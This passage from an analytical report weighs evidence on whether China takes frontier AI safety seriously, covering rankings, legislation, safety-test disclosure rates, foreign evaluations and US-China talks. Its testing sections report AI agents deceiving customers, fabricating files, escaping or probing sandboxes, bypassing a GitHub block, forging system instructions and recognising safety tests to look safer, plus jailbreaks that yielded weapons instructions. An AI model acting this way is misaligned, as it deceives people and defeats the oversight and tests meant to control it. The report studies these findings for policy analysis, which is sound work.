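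The ranking is unusually believable because it does so little for China's image abroad. Had CAICT wanted to persuade foreigners that Beijing feared losing control of AI, it would have ranked that risk higher. CAICT also has a central role in companies' safety commitments, so the ranking is some guide to what the companies hear from the government. The report left out chemical, biological and nuclear risks altogether, which surprised Concordia AI because CAICT's president had stressed them in public. The omission might reflect a division of work with another agency, or plain neglect. (CAICT published tests of coding models on the same day, and those took the risk of cyberattacks seriously.)

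Xi's keynote came eight months later, and officials may have changed their priorities since. The early signs are mixed. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reported in the week of that keynote that the authorities had begun to build a safety benchmark, a common test for AI models, aimed at data leaks and false answers. CAICT had ranked present-day problems like these above loss of control. A higher ranking for loss of control in CAICT's next report would be better evidence of a change than another speech.

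### Standards and the missing AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, announced plans for an AI law in 2023. By late 2025 the national legislature had become vaguer about it, and *AI Safety in China #24* judged that the law was not an urgent priority. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had led the drafting of a model law, was arguing for faster progress. He also wanted the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or release of extremely dangerous AI, which suggests that the government had no such explicit power at the time. Zhou admitted that Chinese lawyers disagreed on whether they needed a comprehensive law.

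Parliament did address AI in a more limited way. *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection* (Singh, 2025) describes an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that was meant to support AI research, improve ethics rules and strengthen risk checks. These are mostly tasks for the government, and they don't specify which models developers are barred from releasing.

Chinese officials repeatedly promised in 2026 to speed up work on AI legislation, but in December China still had no comprehensive AI law. In March the justice minister promised to speed up research into AI legislation, according to Trivium China's *China to speed up efforts on AI regulation* (2026). On 31 July a spokesman for the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, said it would accelerate work on an AI law and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and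 steadily, according to TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程*. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, a deputy department head at the commission, promised to accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI, as Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports.

A promise to accelerate has no deadline, so it is almost impossible to break. The promises came from several parts of the state, and they show that the subject is back on the government's agenda after a quiet 2025. But they don't show whether the law will cover frontier safety, which will stay unclear until there is a draft to read.

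Foreign coverage of Wang's briefing shows how easily readers can fill that gap themselves. The South Korean broadcaster SBS, in *중, '통제 불능' 우려 확산에 AI 규제 강화*, presented the plans as a response to fears of losing control of AI. Wang does not mention loss of control in Caixin's account or in ITHome's *国家发改委：强化对 AI 就业替代风险监测预警，做好兜底性、普惠性社会保障*, where he talks about lost jobs, deepfakes, privacy and emotional dependence on AI. Standards for the "whole life cycle" could well include tests for loss of control, but this is a guess because the standards haven't been written yet.

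The most promising part of the briefing was Wang's statement that developers and operators should make safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities public, reported in Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*. He also offered companies transition periods and protected spaces for experiments. Compulsory disclosure would give foreign analysts new facts to check. It was apparently not in place a month later, when Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, urged mandatory incident reporting at a forum in Hong Kong, according to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*. At the same forum Wen Gao, the laboratory director who had co-written a warning about self-improving AI in 2021, said that "development is paramount". He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own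 goals.

The National Data Administration's draft data rules are more specific, and they again focus on content. etnet's *【ＡＩ】國家數據局擬完善數據規則，賦能AI創新發展* reports that AI companies must not generate material that endangers national security or goes against mainstream values. A company that had taken reasonable precautions could face reduced liability or none. This would give developers a legal reason to document their content controls, but they would have no similar reason to document tests for catastrophic misuse unless a regulator also counted those tests toward reducing liability.

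Officials also publicise how many AI standards China has produced. The industry ministry had nearly 200 key standards by August, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026), and in November the market regulator said that China had led work on 78 international ones. These totals reveal little about frontier safety, and a single standard requiring a test for biological misuse would be better evidence of China's seriousness than all 78. According to Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026), 49 of them cover particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing, and the other 29 cover general matters, including data governance and security. The regulator also mentioned an international guideline on generative AI, which deals with deepfakes and with "poisoning", or tampering with a model through its training data.

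### Would a Chinese SB 53 be believed?

Some researchers who study Chinese AI regulation argue that Beijing could make its appeals for cooperation credible by passing binding rules at least as strong as SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026. The law requires the largest developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. They must also report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

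The researchers argue that American leaders will discount Chinese speeches as long as Chinese companies disclose less about safety than American ones do. They also think disclosure rules would benefit Beijing whatever Washington did, because a catastrophe would hurt China too. The filing regime shows that the state could enforce such rules.

A rule would be better evidence than a speech, but its value as evidence depends heavily on enforcement. A government that didn't care about catastrophe could pass the same rule, let companies publish vague plans and never fine anyone. In California, outsiders have some chance of noticing this because reporters can investigate and employees can talk to them. Chinese censors can remove such reports, so the same rule would be weaker evidence of the government's concern in China.

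If developers had to publish their test results for open-weight models, foreign laboratories could repeat the tests and catch false claims. Protection for employees who speak out would give people inside the companies a right to contradict the official account. That might make it the hardest provision for Beijing to grant sincerely, and a government that was not serious about safety would have the most reason to leave it out.

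Stricter Chinese rules would not necessarily be more credible to outsiders. Beijing could add biological and cyberattack tests to the filing regime and refuse to approve models that failed. That would be stricter than SB 53, which lets developers launch models without the state's permission. But if the regulator kept the results secret, as a government might when they concern dangerous capabilities, Washington would see only another announcement. Because Beijing could regulate strictly without showing it publicly, the lack of a Chinese SB 53 is only moderate evidence that it isn't serious about AI safety.

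Even a visible and well-enforced law might not persuade American officials who already suspect that Beijing talks about safety to gain an advantage, but it would at least give them something specific to look for. If a regulator blocked a popular model for failing a biological test, and outsiders could confirm the failure, Beijing would have made a sacrifice for frontier safety that it has so far visibly made only for other kinds of safety.

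## What do published safety evaluations reveal, and what does silence mean?

A test result is easier to check than a promise, because others can try to repeat the test. It can still mislead even when every number is correct, because the tester chooses what to test, which version of the model to use, how hard to push it and which results to publish.

### Misleading with correct numbers

Even an accurate score of 95 per cent on safety tests doesn't measure catastrophic risk if the tests were about politics. CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, has compared Chinese tests with foreign ones. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, it found that foreign tests tend to focus on frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests mostly check whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values.

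In July 2026, a research centre under the same ministry began to build a safety benchmark that follows the Chinese pattern. Chen lists its six dimensions as content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy protection and trustworthiness. The benchmark will also cover "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, so it may touch on weapons and cyberattacks, but none of the six dimensions is specifically about them. It will include 31 risks in five categories. China's content standard for generative AI also lists 31, so the designers may have started from that list. The centre invited companies to help build the benchmark, so some developers may help design a test that is later used on their own models.

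A developer can also report on a version of the model that differs from the one people use. DeepSeek reported in its technical papers that users could often get round its model's safeguards, but claimed that a separate "risk control system" had solved the problem. If that system runs only on DeepSeek's own service, it doesn't cover copies of the model that people download and run themselves. Even on DeepSeek's website, China Media Project researchers using DeepSeek-R1 in English got instructions for making fentanyl, anthrax and explosives within about five minutes. They also got recipes from Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, with a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. The group studies media rather than chemistry, so an expert would have to confirm its view that the instructions were accurate.

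Weak effort by the tester is harder to spot. In July 2026 British and American government testers had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network ten times, and it succeeded once, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. If its true success rate is one in ten, a tester who tries once has a 90 per cent chance of seeing only failure, and one who tries three times has a 73 per cent chance. A developer that wanted a reassuring result could therefore probably get one by stopping after a few attempts.

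A laboratory might run twenty tests and publish only the twelve its model passed. Readers could detect the omission only if the laboratory had announced all twenty tests in advance.

### Nine results at launch

In October 2026 SemiAnalysis, a Californian technology research firm, published a count of safety disclosures for 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. The companies were Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, 31 of the models had their own published safety result, and only nine had one at or before launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 presumably had some safety statement that fell short of a result.

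Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) gives more of the counting rules. The researchers gathered 741 product models and 116 research models, then searched the model cards, release notes and technical reports. They counted a disclosure if it gave a figure or a substantive finding about harmful output, ways around the safeguards, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. They didn't count general statements that the company had evaluated the model, or apply a flagship model's result to its other sizes and variants.

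Counting each variant separately has a large effect. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes a thorough test of only the largest, that counts as one disclosure and nine silences. SemiAnalysis warned against ranking the companies by their percentages because they name and divide their models differently. Starting the count in 2021 probably lowers the total too, since few developers anywhere were publishing such tests then. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports for some of their major launches, but there is no matching figure for American developers, so the 3.6 per cent cannot show that Chinese companies disclose less.

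SemiAnalysis also reported that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with public tests covering cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control risks. This finding avoids the problems above because one such model would have disproved it, however the researchers counted variants.

### What silence is worth

SemiAnalysis accepted that companies could have run tests privately. They certainly did for content safety, because the filing rules require it. Matt Sheehan explained in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* that companies spend the overwhelming majority of their required testing time on content. The public seldom sees the results. No comparable rule requires companies to test whether their models can help with biological weapons, so the analyst has to estimate whether any did.

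Assume that a laboratory that doesn't test has nothing to publish and is therefore always silent. If laboratories that test publish their results one time in ten, they are silent nine times in ten, so silence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. An analyst who gave a laboratory a 0.4 chance of testing would lower that only to about 0.38 after seeing no results. If laboratories that test publish nine times in ten, the ratio is 0.1, and the analyst's estimate falls to about 0.06.

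SemiAnalysis's count gives a rough idea of which case applies in China. The share of releases that developers tested, multiplied by the share of those tests they published, must equal 3.6 per cent. The table shows the share of tests published under four hypothetical testing rates, assuming all 857 releases are alike.

| If developers tested this share of releases | They published results for this share of the tested ones | Chance that they tested a release with no published result |
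|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.6% | 100% |
| 50% | 7.2% | 48% |
| 10% | 36% | 6.6% |
| 5% | 72% | 1.4% |

In every row, silence lowers the estimated probability of testing by less than four percentage points. An analyst who concludes from the 3.6 per cent figure that Chinese developers rarely test their models must therefore have already believed it.

A developer's silence about safety testing is more informative if it has published results before. DeepSeek published jailbreak figures for an earlier model, but a researcher who studies Chinese AI regulation found no documented safety testing before the company released the weights of V3.2. This gap is stronger evidence that tests were not run than silence from a company that never publishes results, though a rushed launch could also explain it.

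At least one anonymous researcher has claimed that DeepSeek tests new models for dangerous capabilities before release but doesn't mention it. The same researcher thought there was less than a one-in-five chance that DeepSeek runs these tests to the highest current standard. DeepSeek states in its public documents that it carries out safety evaluations and attack tests and has internal systems for managing risk, but it doesn't connect these statements to results for a particular model.

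The anonymous claim makes DeepSeek look good, and no outsider can check it. If someone would be 1.5 times as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false, an analyst who initially gave it a 20% chance of being true would raise that to about 27%. The claim would deserve more weight if the source had named a test, a date and a decision that depended on the result.

### Closed channels

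Some of the silence comes from the state rather than the companies. Colville, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, explains that rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. (Colville, whose China Media Project work is cited earlier, is now an analyst at ASPI, an Australian think tank.) The United States has no comprehensive federal requirement to tell the public either. But when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face told the public before OpenAI published its own account. In China, a company in Hugging Face's position might also report only to the authorities.

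Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test* reports that the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index commended China's binding requirements for incident reporting, which gave Chinese firms stronger accountability than Western ones on some measures. That praise is reasonable if the question is whether Chinese regulators learn about incidents, but the requirements don't help an analyst in Washington learn about them.

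Z.ai had published a list of software vulnerabilities that its GLM-5.3 model had identified, and claimed that all of them were already public. It then removed the list from its website. According to the website, future findings will appear through state vulnerability databases. The removal is denial in effect, because the list would have shown outsiders something about what the model could do, but a government may also want to control such lists because attackers can use them.

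DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand over their passports, which also limits what outsiders can learn. Engineers who cannot travel are less likely to meet anyone who might ask about a failed safety test. But an employer protecting trade secrets would impose the same restriction. Colville also points to a well-documented decline under Xi Jinping in public information about emergencies and incidents of all kinds. Since officials are secretive about so much else, their secrecy about AI is only weak evidence that they have something particular to hide.

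In October 2026 Colville reported that ByteDance was expanding its AI safety testing, but more testing doesn't necessarily mean more disclosure. To judge what the expansion reveals about the company, an outsider would need to know which risks the tests cover and whether a bad result could delay a product.

### Criticism from inside China

Chinese organisations do publish unfavourable findings about Chinese models. These come from academies such as CAICT, universities and the developers themselves, not from the China AI Safety and Development Association, China's nearest equivalent to the British and American AI institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* that the association did not appear set up to test frontier models independently.

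In November 2025 CAICT published its tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as controllable. In tests that asked for code in ordinary language, people without expert knowledge got working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts, and 9.5 per cent of the outputs could have caused real harm without changes. The models refused fewer than 40 per cent of the more advanced prompt attacks and resisted 53.7 per cent of requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes.

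Chinese researchers have also reported worrying behaviour by AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out long tasks with little supervision. In *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, published by The Straits Times, Reuters reviewed more than 200 documents and found at least 20 studies or evaluations since 2025 in which agents running on Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or pushed against their limits. In one of them, researchers from Beihang University, Peking University and two other organisations had agents compete for customers in a simulated tender. Agents using models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot made at least one false claim in 84 to 88 per cent of sessions. When the researchers let the agents learn from earlier rounds, deception rose by 12 to 20 percentage points. American models behaved similarly. Reuters found no evidence that a Chinese agent had escaped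 to the wider internet by itself.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes safety evaluations as well as frameworks. Concordia AI contributed to a technical report on putting the laboratory's risk framework into practice, listed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*. In a study with the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, the laboratory's researchers tested how 11 agents handled broken tools and missing files. Agents using both Chinese and American models sometimes invented results or fabricated files instead of admitting failure. The laboratory also worked with other Chinese institutions to build PACEbench, which tests whether models can carry out realistic cyberattacks. Seven frontier models managed some simple tasks, but none got past real defences such as a web application firewall. The researchers concluded in 2025 that current models were not yet a significant threat.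 Such conclusions date quickly. Kimi K3 completed its simulated attack the following summer, though on a network without active defences.

Bad safety results often don't hurt the organisation that publishes them, so publishing them is weaker evidence of candour than it seems. CAICT doesn't sell the models it rated, and as a tester it benefits when people believe that models need testing. University researchers can advance their careers by finding striking failures. In September 2026 an Alibaba business group published a comparison of how readily different models try to leave a sandbox, the closed environment in which developers test them. The group acknowledged that Alibaba's own Qwen3.8 made such attempts, but it ranked GLM-5.3, from its competitor Z.ai, as the model most inclined to do so.

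DeepSeek's reports on its own agents are better evidence. The company disclosed that after it denied its model access to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, the model reached the site by another route. The model also tried to forge official system instructions and brought down internal systems. A communications office trying to impress foreign customers is unlikely to have chosen these details. The disclosure probably did DeepSeek little harm, though, because Xiaomi and Z.ai had reported some similar behaviour and engineers value this kind of information.

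None of the papers Colville examined describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured sandbox or causing an incident in another organisation's systems. Such incidents may never have happened in China, or companies may leave them out of what they publish. The papers also don't show how much influence safety results have. CAICT, for example, was rating open-source models that anyone could already download, so a "high risk" rating came too late to stop their release. If the next versions from the same developers refused far more attacks, that would be some evidence that the ratings had mattered.

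### Testing Chinese models from abroad

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so foreign testers don't have to rely on what the developers publish. Once a tester has downloaded the weights, the developer cannot see the questions or replace the model with a better-behaved version. The tester can also run as many tests as its computers allow.

Such tests can reveal what a developer has left out. In its technical writing on Kimi K3, Moonshot described trouble controlling its agents but didn't mention their tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers. In August 2026 Frontier Security, an American start-up, tested the model in a sandbox that the company had mistakenly left open to a few websites, including GitHub. According to Colville, the model went straight to GitHub.

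The most detailed recent government test also concerned Kimi K3. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) conducted it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) announced the findings on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and just before the planned release of its weights.

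They used two tests. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, measures how far a model gets towards exploiting each of 41 vulnerabilities in V8, a component of the Chrome browser. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network with about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The figures below come from The Decoder's account.

| Measure | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
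|---|---|---|---|
| Average ExploitBench score | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Vulnerabilities leading to full control, out of 41 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in the network attack, out of 32 | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The network in the second test had no active defenders, so a real attack would be harder. The testers also switched off the safeguards on the closed American models to measure their full ability, so the table compares what the models can do, not how well their safeguards work. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not block the work, and the model helped with both kinds of attack without objection. That finding is not in the table, but it matters more for judging how serious Moonshot is about safety.

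CAICT, a Chinese ministry's academy, had already found that coding models from other Chinese companies often failed to refuse harmful requests. The China Media Project, a group critical of Beijing, had obtained weapons instructions from two more chatbots. These organizations and two foreign governments have little reason to coordinate a false story, so their agreement is good evidence that the models they tested had weak safeguards against misuse.

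Moonshot can make a model refuse requests when it has to. NIST reports that CAISI found an earlier model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to be highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot added these political restrictions even though users can remove them from an open-weight model, so the ease of removing safeguards would not by itself explain a decision to leave out cyber safeguards. This fits the reputational explanation, in which companies do the safety work that someone rewards or requires.

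CAISI's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026 shows how far a developer's account can differ from an outsider's. DeepSeek presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports that CAISI placed it nearer to GPT-5, about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI used nine benchmarks, two of them private, according to Russian site Takoekino's *Правительство США утверждает, что лучшие китайские ИИ-модели отстают от американских* (2026). On a public science test, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and Opus 4.6 91. The gaps were widest on the private tests, including a cybersecurity test on which DeepSeek's model scored about 32 per cent and GPT-5.5 71.

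DeepSeek may have tuned its model to well-known public tests, or CAISI may have picked private ones that suit American models. Outsiders can't repeat the private tests to check, and CAISI works for a government that wants to be ahead. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that British testers put the gap for leading Chinese open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In July, officials from China's internet regulator told a foreign diplomat that Kimi K3 was three to six months behind. Both Western institutes had estimated a larger gap for the earlier models, so the officials don't seem to have been hiding how capable their released models were.

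### What outside testers cannot reach

All these tests used models that their developers had chosen to make available, so they reveal nothing about any stronger model that a company keeps for its own engineers or a government client. A test on downloaded weights also cannot show whether the developer ran the same test before release, or what its managers did with the result.

Foreign access may also narrow. On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls. According to Colville's summary, the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly capable of writing and running malicious code, escaping sandboxes or copying itself, unless the technology was already public. Other frontier models would need a licence if they had at least two trillion parameters, used at least 10²⁶ calculations in training, or ranked in the top ten on a leaderboard. A commerce ministry spokesperson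 implied that developers releasing such models openly would get automatic, immediate licences.

If the ministries adopt the ban, foreign testers may see only the models that Chinese authorities consider safe enough to export. Good results from those models would be weaker evidence about Chinese AI as a whole. Yet a government that took cyberattacks seriously might well adopt the same ban to keep dangerous models from spreading. Enforcing it would also require testing models for cyberattack abilities. An analyst could learn something from whether the authorities ever explained why they stopped a release, even if they kept the test secret.

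### Models that recognise a test

A tester with full access to a model can still get a misleading result, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Neo Research, a safety laboratory in Singapore, studied this in 2026 with a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in fictional situations where something threatens its goals or continued operation. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60 per cent for "evaluation awareness", which means recognising the scenario as a test and adjusting responses. Z.ai's GLM 5.1 scored 39 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17 per cent. An American model, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, scored highest, at nearly 80 per cent.

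Suppose that three models would each misbehave in 20 per cent of real situations, but always behave well when they recognise a test. Testers would see misbehaviour in about 17 per cent of tests if the model recognises 17 per cent of them, 8 per cent if it recognises 60 per cent, and 4 per cent if it recognises 80 per cent. The model that recognises the most tests would look safest, even though all three are equally dangerous.

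DeepSeek therefore deserves little credit for its low score, which Neo's researchers attributed to weaker reasoning rather than to any principle. The reasoning V4 Pro wrote before answering showed that it had recognised the scenario as fictional, but it didn't consistently act on this. Testers can notice the problem by comparing the written reasoning with the answer, and they can also make their tests look more like ordinary use.

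A misleading score like this can arise without anyone at Moonshot or Anthropic intending it, so it is not deception in the sense that matters for judging a country's safety posture. It could become deception if a developer found out that its model behaved well only when it detected a test, and published the good score without disclosing that.

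## What does taking part in talks and institutions reveal?

Attending talks on AI safety takes only some flights and a few days of officials' time. Governments can do this whether or not their leaders fear a catastrophe, so attendance alone is weak evidence that they do. Attending can also help a country gain standing as a responsible power and learn what the other side is worried about, and the other side may put off new restrictions while the talks continue.

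If Beijing was hoping for that last reward in 2026, it did not get it. On 16 November, three days before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

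Leaders' summits are even weaker evidence than specialist talks, because AI is only one item on the agenda. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides also dealt with tariffs, coal and rare earths when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Xi would probably have made the trip even if the two sides had not planned to discuss AI.

### From Bletchley to Geneva

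In November 2023, China, the United States and more than two dozen other countries signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They acknowledged that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberately or by accident, and promised to keep talking. The declaration did not require them to test any model or withhold one from release.

The summit may still have mattered inside China. In their Carnegie study, Singer and colleagues argue that inviting prominent Chinese figures to such events helped make AI safety a respectable policy concern there, though it ranked below economic growth. Attendance can therefore influence a government's later policy even when it is poor evidence of what the government's policy was beforehand.

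Later that month Xi met President Joe Biden in Woodside, California. According to the Los Angeles Times, Xi and his foreign minister seemed sincere in wanting an emergency channel for AI between the two governments. The leaders authorised talks, which began in Geneva in May 2024, and the United States sent a large and hopeful delegation. Four people present told the newspaper that the Chinese side dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls.

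The delegates did not express alarm about runaway AI, though they could easily have done so to an audience that had flown in to hear it. This is evidence against the view that China stages its concern about AI. It is also evidence that the Chinese government was not yet serious about loss of control in 2024, because the officials it chose to send did not regard the problem as a practical one.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". If he is right, this second inference is weaker, because a delegate who privately worried about runaway AI might still have called it academic for fear that agreeing could lead to limits on Chinese developers.

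Sullivan also thinks Chinese leaders were less convinced than Americans that human-level AI was coming, which made the extreme risks seem abstract. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, doubts that they were so uninterested or so ignorant of the risks. He said Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and many were impressed by Anthropic's Mythos "to the point of despair". He thinks China is behind because it lacks computing power, not because it chose a different goal. But his evidence is mostly about ambition, and engineers who envy Mythos may not fear losing control of it.

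The Los Angeles Times warns of a pattern in which China claims to be behind in a field and wins concessions as a result, as it did when joining the World Trade Organization. An analyst should therefore compare any claim of weakness made in talks with outside test results. Chinese officials don't always claim weakness, however. The internet regulator's estimate for Kimi K3 put China closer to the lead than Western testers' estimates for earlier Chinese models did.

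### A limit on nuclear weapons

Six months after Geneva, Biden and Xi met in Peru and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times describes this as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which would be a much broader promise. Under what Biden and Xi agreed, an AI system could still interpret the radar data that reaches the person who decides.

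The promise required very little of either government, since neither was known to want a machine to make that decision, and it included no way to check compliance. Sullivan valued it as a first step. The promise also suggests that Chinese officials who won't discuss runaway AI in general may accept a limit on one use of AI.

### The incident channel

After Mythos appeared in April 2026, the US and Chinese governments became more interested in talking. Trump and Xi agreed at their Beijing summit in May to hold new talks on AI safety, but two months later they had announced few details (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*).

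The first round of the China-US dialogue on AI took place in the United States in September. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) quotes the Chinese commerce ministry as saying that it was part of the regular trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led it, according to United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper.

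He Lifeng is senior enough to make commitments, which counts in China's favour. But he is also China's chief trade negotiator, and export controls, which the Chinese side turned to in Geneva, are already part of his job. When he spoke to Bessent by video on 6 November, he complained about recent American trade restrictions. Xinhua's official account, *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026), doesn't mention AI. However, Washington had put its treasury secretary in charge, so it was also handling AI safety through trade officials.

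At the Washington summit later in September, the two governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and scheduled another round of dialogue for November. They did not explain what would count as an incident or what each side would have to tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.)

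Suppose an AI agent built by a Chinese company escapes from a test and breaks into an American hospital's network. Paul Triolo told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that each government would first have to require its own companies to report such events. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and would probably need technical staff. Chinese companies must already report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but an escape that damaged nothing might not qualify.

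The most detailed public agenda for the November round appeared in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster. The article proposed that the two sides define "major risk" and serious loss of control, then settle which incidents they must report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if someone fails to report. Such a rule would have real drawbacks for China, since its own companies would have embarrassing incidents too. However, a media account can suggest an idea that no negotiator ever proposes.

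Bessent instead expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. This is easier than accepting a duty to report. Trump had told reporters in September that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up". If Chinese delegates share little in these talks, they will be behaving much as Trump has said the United States will.

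### What happened in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

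The Chinese accounts are vaguer. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi said the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's foreign ministry used similar words and named no limits on military systems.

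Xi may have agreed to what Bessent described, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish a restriction on its own army. Or Xi may have made his usual general remark about human control, and Bessent may have made it sound more definite. Bessent was presenting the results of a trip he had just taken, so he had a reason to make them sound substantial. An analyst looking for exaggeration here should check the American account as carefully as the Chinese one.

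The leaders could put an agreement in writing when they wanted to. Anews' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026) reports that on that same Thursday, Trump, Xi and Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They may have left military AI out because they had too little time to agree on a text, or because one of them didn't want one.

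Even a written version might have had little effect. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander could satisfy the rule by approving an entire operation, or would have to confirm each strike. Armies already have humans approve major operations, so the looser rule would change almost nothing. The stricter rule would be a bigger concession for China. Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI so that it can decide faster than its opponents.

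### Did the November dialogue take place?

United Daily News, apparently the only outlet to give a date, reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. According to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, a Bloomberg reporter asked on 8 October when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend, and a foreign ministry spokesperson referred the reporter to the department responsible. On 24 November, a Caixin caption still described the meeting as set for that month.

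By early December neither government appeared to have announced that the meeting had taken place, and there was no public result. Other meetings that autumn are easier to trace. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) gives dates and subjects for two November meetings between American and Chinese defence officials, one on crisis communications and one on unsafe encounters at sea. China's commerce ministry also announced the September round of the AI dialogue within days.

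The lack of an announcement is some evidence that the AI meeting slipped, but it doesn't settle the matter after less than a week. Say an analyst initially gave the 27 November meeting an 80 per cent chance of going ahead, and thought that a completed meeting had a 70 per cent chance of becoming public by 3 December. Finding no report would lower the first figure to about 55 per cent. (Both starting numbers are invented.)

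A postponement would reveal little about China unless the analyst knew who had asked for it. Either side could have preferred to wait, since Washington had just tightened its chip rules, which might have annoyed Beijing, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December.

### Institutions with members but little power

Joining or founding an institution takes more effort than attending a meeting, and the institution's authority, budget and staff show how much more. The China AI Safety and Development Association did not look powerful when Singer and colleagues studied it in 2025. It was a coalition of existing institutions rather than a new agency, and its listed phone number and address were at Tsinghua University. The researchers found its leaders' claim of government support credible, but its exact relationship to the government was unclear.

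The study drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language documents. It concluded that the association existed mainly to represent China abroad, and suggested that the government backed it largely because it wanted a part in global discussions of AI. That fits the reputational explanation. But the people who built the association had other reasons. A small group of Chinese scientists had been worrying about advanced AI since the late 2010s, before there were any AI safety summits for China to join. Singer and colleagues see the association as a victory for these scientists.

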